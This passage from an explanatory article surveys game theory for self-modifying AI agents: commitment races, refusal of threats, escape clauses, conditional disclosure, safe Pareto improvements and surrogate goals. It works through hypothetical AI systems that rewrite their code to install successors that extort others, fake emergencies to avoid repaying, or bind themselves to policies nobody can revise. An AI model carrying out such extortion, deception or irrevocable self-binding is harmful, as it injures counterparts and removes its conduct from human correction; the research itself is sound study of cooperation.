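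In Chicken, the agent would yield to a committed opponent slightly less than three quarters of the time. The opponent then gets a little less than the 3 it could have had if both had yielded. The agent gets about 0.75, compared with 1 if it always yielded, which seems a small loss for removing the opponent's reason to race. The policy also limits the losses from honest disagreement. If one agent thinks $6 is its fair share and the other thinks $5 is, they still reach a deal about five times out of six.

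This works against opponents that consider how others will respond before they commit. But an opponent may already have bound itself to insist because it expected to meet agents that give way, as perhaps most do. The two then crash a quarter of the time, and neither can prevent it.

The April 2025 forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* relied on a simpler defence, not simulating the other side until you have made your own commitment. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) A note soon added to the post reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, leaving only the claim that the proposal might keep a small overlap between two demands from turning into a disaster.

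### Threats

Everything that makes a promise to repay believable can make extortion believable too. Suppose a threatener can damage the target's machines, which would cost the target 5 and the threatener 1, and it demands 3 for not doing so. The payoffs, with the threatener's first, depend on which of them has bound itself:

| | Target not bound | Target bound to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Threatener not bound** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
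| **Threatener bound to attack unless paid** | 3, −3 | −1, −5 |

A threatener that hasn't bound itself gets nothing, because it would lose 1 by attacking after a refusal. If it first installs a successor that attacks unless paid, and the target sees this, the target pays 3 to avoid losing 5.

If the target has already bound itself to refuse, and the threatener knows it, the threatener would lose 1 by going ahead, so it leaves the target alone. The target loses nothing by refusing, because it is never attacked.

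A refusal program may not deter a threatener that can't see whether the target has installed it. If *p* is the chance that the target will refuse, the threatener's expected gain from binding itself is 3(1 − *p*) − *p*, which is positive when *p* is below 3/4. If the threatener's decision really doesn't depend on the target's code, the refusal program only raises the target's loss from 3 to 5. (A causal agent reasons this way in the retro blackmail problem, even though its decision there does affect the prediction.) When more than three quarters of potential targets refuse, a threatener that can't tell which ones will do so can expect to lose by binding itself, so refusal also protects the targets that would have paid.

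A refusal program also has to recognise threats. If it rejects every demand that comes with a bad consequence, it will refuse to pay a supplier that stops deliveries when customers don't pay. A better rule is to ignore threats that the sender makes only because it expects the target to give in. The target could test this by simulating what the sender would do if the target never paid. A supplier would still stop deliveries, but an extortionist would not make the threat.

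But the target has to simulate the program that decided to make the threat, and that program may no longer exist after installing its successor. Simulating the successor isn't enough, because it attacks anyone who refuses, so this test can't distinguish it from the supplier.

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that verifying a commitment often takes work from both sides. The victim of a threat, unlike a lender, has little reason to help make the commitment credible. A kidnapper, for example, can't easily get a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. The post makes an exception for simple automatic devices, which are too crude for a complicated trade but suit destructive threats well.

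Kokotajlo is less reassured by how rare such threats are among people today, because an AI system can make a devastating commitment just by changing its code. Some systems may also be harder to retaliate against than people are, and a system may not expect to meet others that would exploit a reputation for weakness.

### Promises that meet the unexpected

Kokotajlo recalls that when he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he couldn't make the resolution binding. A program that can rewrite its own code can bind itself, so it may install a policy that looks right today and keep following it after learning why it was wrong.

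An automatic system for nuclear retaliation could launch by mistake. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that deterrence has led to mistaken near-launches because of details nobody had foreseen, such as unusual weather. Even a simple device needs a good model of its surroundings to act only when it should. If a device has a 1 percent chance each year of mistaking something harmless for an attack, the chance of at least one mistake in 30 years is about 26 percent.

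The obvious remedy is an escape clause, such as having the borrower's successor repay "unless an emergency makes repayment disastrous". But the promiser can then no longer prove that the program sends 6 on every run covered by the theorem's assumptions, only that it does so on those runs where its test finds no emergency. The proof may be just as rigorous, but the counterpart now has to estimate how often the test will find one.

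The lender breaks even when the chance of repayment is two thirds, so it could tolerate a clause that excuses repayment in genuine emergencies, even if these arise in 5 or 20 percent of cases. Faked emergencies are a bigger problem. If the promiser can fake the evidence for less than the 6 it would save, it has a reason to do so every time. A vague clause makes this worse, and so does a learned system that judges what counts as an emergency, because nobody can prove much about when that system will excuse repayment.

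The parties could instead charge for the exit. For example, the program might pay 6 on the due date or 7 a month later, whichever the promiser chooses. The lender doesn't have to verify an emergency, because the promiser will choose to pay late only if the extra month is worth more than 1 to it. The proof is nearly as strong as before, since every run ends in one of two exact payments. Once the promiser has chosen to pay late, the program just has to keep 7 in reserve instead of 6.

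This doesn't help with events that neither party could assess in advance. To handle them, an agent has to leave some decisions to its later judgement, and the counterpart has to trust that judgement without a proof. That may still be the better choice for a retaliation policy meant to last for decades, if such a policy is worth installing at all.

### Private information

A proof about the borrower's code doesn't show the lender whether the project is any good. The borrower may know, but might not want to open its records to a stranger, since they could also reveal its customers or trade secrets.

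*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies this problem with an example about war. Country 1 offers to split a disputed territory, and country 2 either accepts or fights. Only country 2 knows whether its army is strong or weak.

Suppose the territory is worth 10 and each side loses 1 by fighting. A strong country 2 wins 80 percent of the time, so war is worth 7 to it, and a weak one wins 20 percent of the time, so war is worth 1. Country 1 can offer 7, which either type accepts, and keep 3. Or it can offer 1 and keep 9 if country 2 is weak, but if country 2 is strong, they fight and country 1 expects only 1. Country 1 does better on average with the low offer whenever it thinks the chance that country 2 is weak is above a quarter. It then makes that offer, and if country 2 is strong, they fight a war that both would rather have avoided.

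Country 2 could prove its strength by letting inspectors assess its army, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Country 1 wouldn't risk a sneak attack on a guess, but it would attack if it knew the location. So a strong country 2 keeps the inspectors out, and the war happens.

DiGiovanni and Clifton let each side disclose information only if the other side has made certain commitments. Country 2's program reveals its information only to a program that is committed to leaving the weak point alone and offering an agreed split. With the numbers above, a strong country 2 could get 8 and leave country 1 with 2, so each would have 1 more than it expects from war. A weak country 2 would still get 1. It can't pose as strong to collect 8, because the disclosure is verifiable.

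Their general theorem resembles Tennenholtz's. Players can reach any feasible payoffs in equilibrium if each player, given what it privately knows, expects at least the payoff that the others could hold it down to by punishing it. When the others punish a player, they may share their information among themselves but keep it from that player.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also implement this in programs by extending Oesterheld's program, which usually simulates but occasionally cooperates without simulating. Their version occasionally discloses without simulating too, and a shared source of random numbers ensures that the simulations end. These moves made without simulating leave the program slightly open to exploitation. If they have a probability of 1 percent, a player can gain at most about 2 percent of the game's highest payoff by switching to another program.

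An agent that shows its code may also reveal its private information, so DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for the strategy separate from the private data. Alternatively, copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a sealed box that releases only what their programs have agreed to disclose. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that present AI systems lack the transparency this requires, and that systems from different developers may be unable to understand each other's commitments.

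### Safe Pareto improvements

Parties often know they should avoid a conflict but can't agree on which deal should replace it. If each driver in Chicken expects the other to yield, each expects a payoff of 4, and no agreement can give both that much. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds that a driver who privately expects to yield has a reason to claim otherwise.

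A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how the parties play that leaves none of them worse off than they would have been by default, however the default would have turned out. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduce it with two countries that both want a desert containing oil. Each sends a representative, with or without an army, who either demands the desert or refrains. An army is worth having whatever the other side does, so by default both bring one:

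| With armies | Other demands | Other refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If neither side brings an army, the payoffs are the same, except that two competing demands lead to each country getting 1 instead of war.

The countries trust their representatives' judgement but can't predict what they will do. So both tell their representatives to leave the army at home and to treat two competing demands as if they still gave each country −3. The representatives then face the table above and should choose just as they would have with armies. Whenever they would have gone to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3, and every other result stays the same.

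In the game's symmetric equilibrium, for instance, each country makes a demand with probability 1/4, so war breaks out with probability 1/16. Avoiding war raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. But the countries don't need to know or agree on these probabilities to see that avoiding war can't leave them worse off.

The argument assumes that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each country's instruction must also depend on the other country giving a matching one, since a country that disarmed alone would be invaded. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that programs that read each other can implement these conditional instructions as a program equilibrium.

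#### Surrogate goals

A self-modifying agent can use its successor as the representative. In the threat example, the target could install a successor that treats the destruction of some worthless object as seriously as damage to its machines. If the threatener loses slightly less by destroying the object than by attacking the machines, it will threaten to destroy the object instead. The successor pays as often as the target would have, but if the successor refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses nothing of value instead of 5.

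This is called a surrogate goal. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post.

#### When a safety net makes agents bolder

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) constructs such improvements from programs that renegotiate. Each program makes its usual demand. If the demands clash, each program proposes an outcome that is better for both players than the conflict, and the programs carry it out if their proposals match. A forum summary, *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, describes the main result as a guarantee that each player does at least as well as it would under the trade it likes least. The paper also gives conditions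 under which each player has its own reason to use such a program.

In Chicken, this guarantee would turn a crash into an outcome worth 1 to each driver. If the drivers insist no more often than before, they can only gain. But they may insist more often once they take the guarantee into account. Insisting now earns 4 against a driver who yields and 1 against one who insists, while yielding earns 3 and 1. Insisting is never worse, so both may well insist every time. Each then gets 1, half of what they expected without the guarantee.

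DiGiovanni discusses two conditions meant to prevent this. The first requires an agent to make the same demands it would have made if its counterpart had declined to take part. The second requires it to make the same demands it would have made if it had known *in advance* that its counterpart would decline. Drivers who always insist can meet the first condition, because they insist whether or not the other driver takes part. They fail the second if they would have insisted only half the time without a safety net. Researchers haven't settled which condition is needed.

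Oesterheld has raised another objection, which DiGiovanni also describes. The original argument shows that the new instructions beat the default of telling the representatives to play the game, but not that they beat every other instruction a country could have given. The parties may also favour different safe improvements, and then they have to bargain over which to adopt.

#### Newer versions

Later work requires less of the parties. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) considers commitments that others can verify afterwards, so nobody has to inspect a representative to learn its goals. Sauerberg and Oesterheld use "token games", in which the players first commit to what they will do after each combination of words, then choose the words, which have no effect of their own.

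In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's version of Chicken, a crash costs each driver 9. The players can replace every payoff *v* with 0.5*v* + 2.5 by coordinating their moves and paying each other. A crash then costs 2, a payoff of 1 becomes 3, and the highest payoff stays at 5. The change doesn't affect which choice is best in any situation, so the players should behave as before. Sauerberg and Oesterheld report that allowing payments makes safe improvements considerably more common in randomly generated games.

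*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the same reasoning to someone who chooses which game other people will play. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) discusses surrogate goals for agents built on language models.

The order of an agent's commitments may also matter. DiGiovanni reports an argument that surrogate goals work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. If the agent fixes its demands first, it knows that the threats it provokes will target something it doesn't yet care about, so it has little reason not to ask for too much. An agent that races to bind itself may therefore give up its best protection against the conflict that follows.
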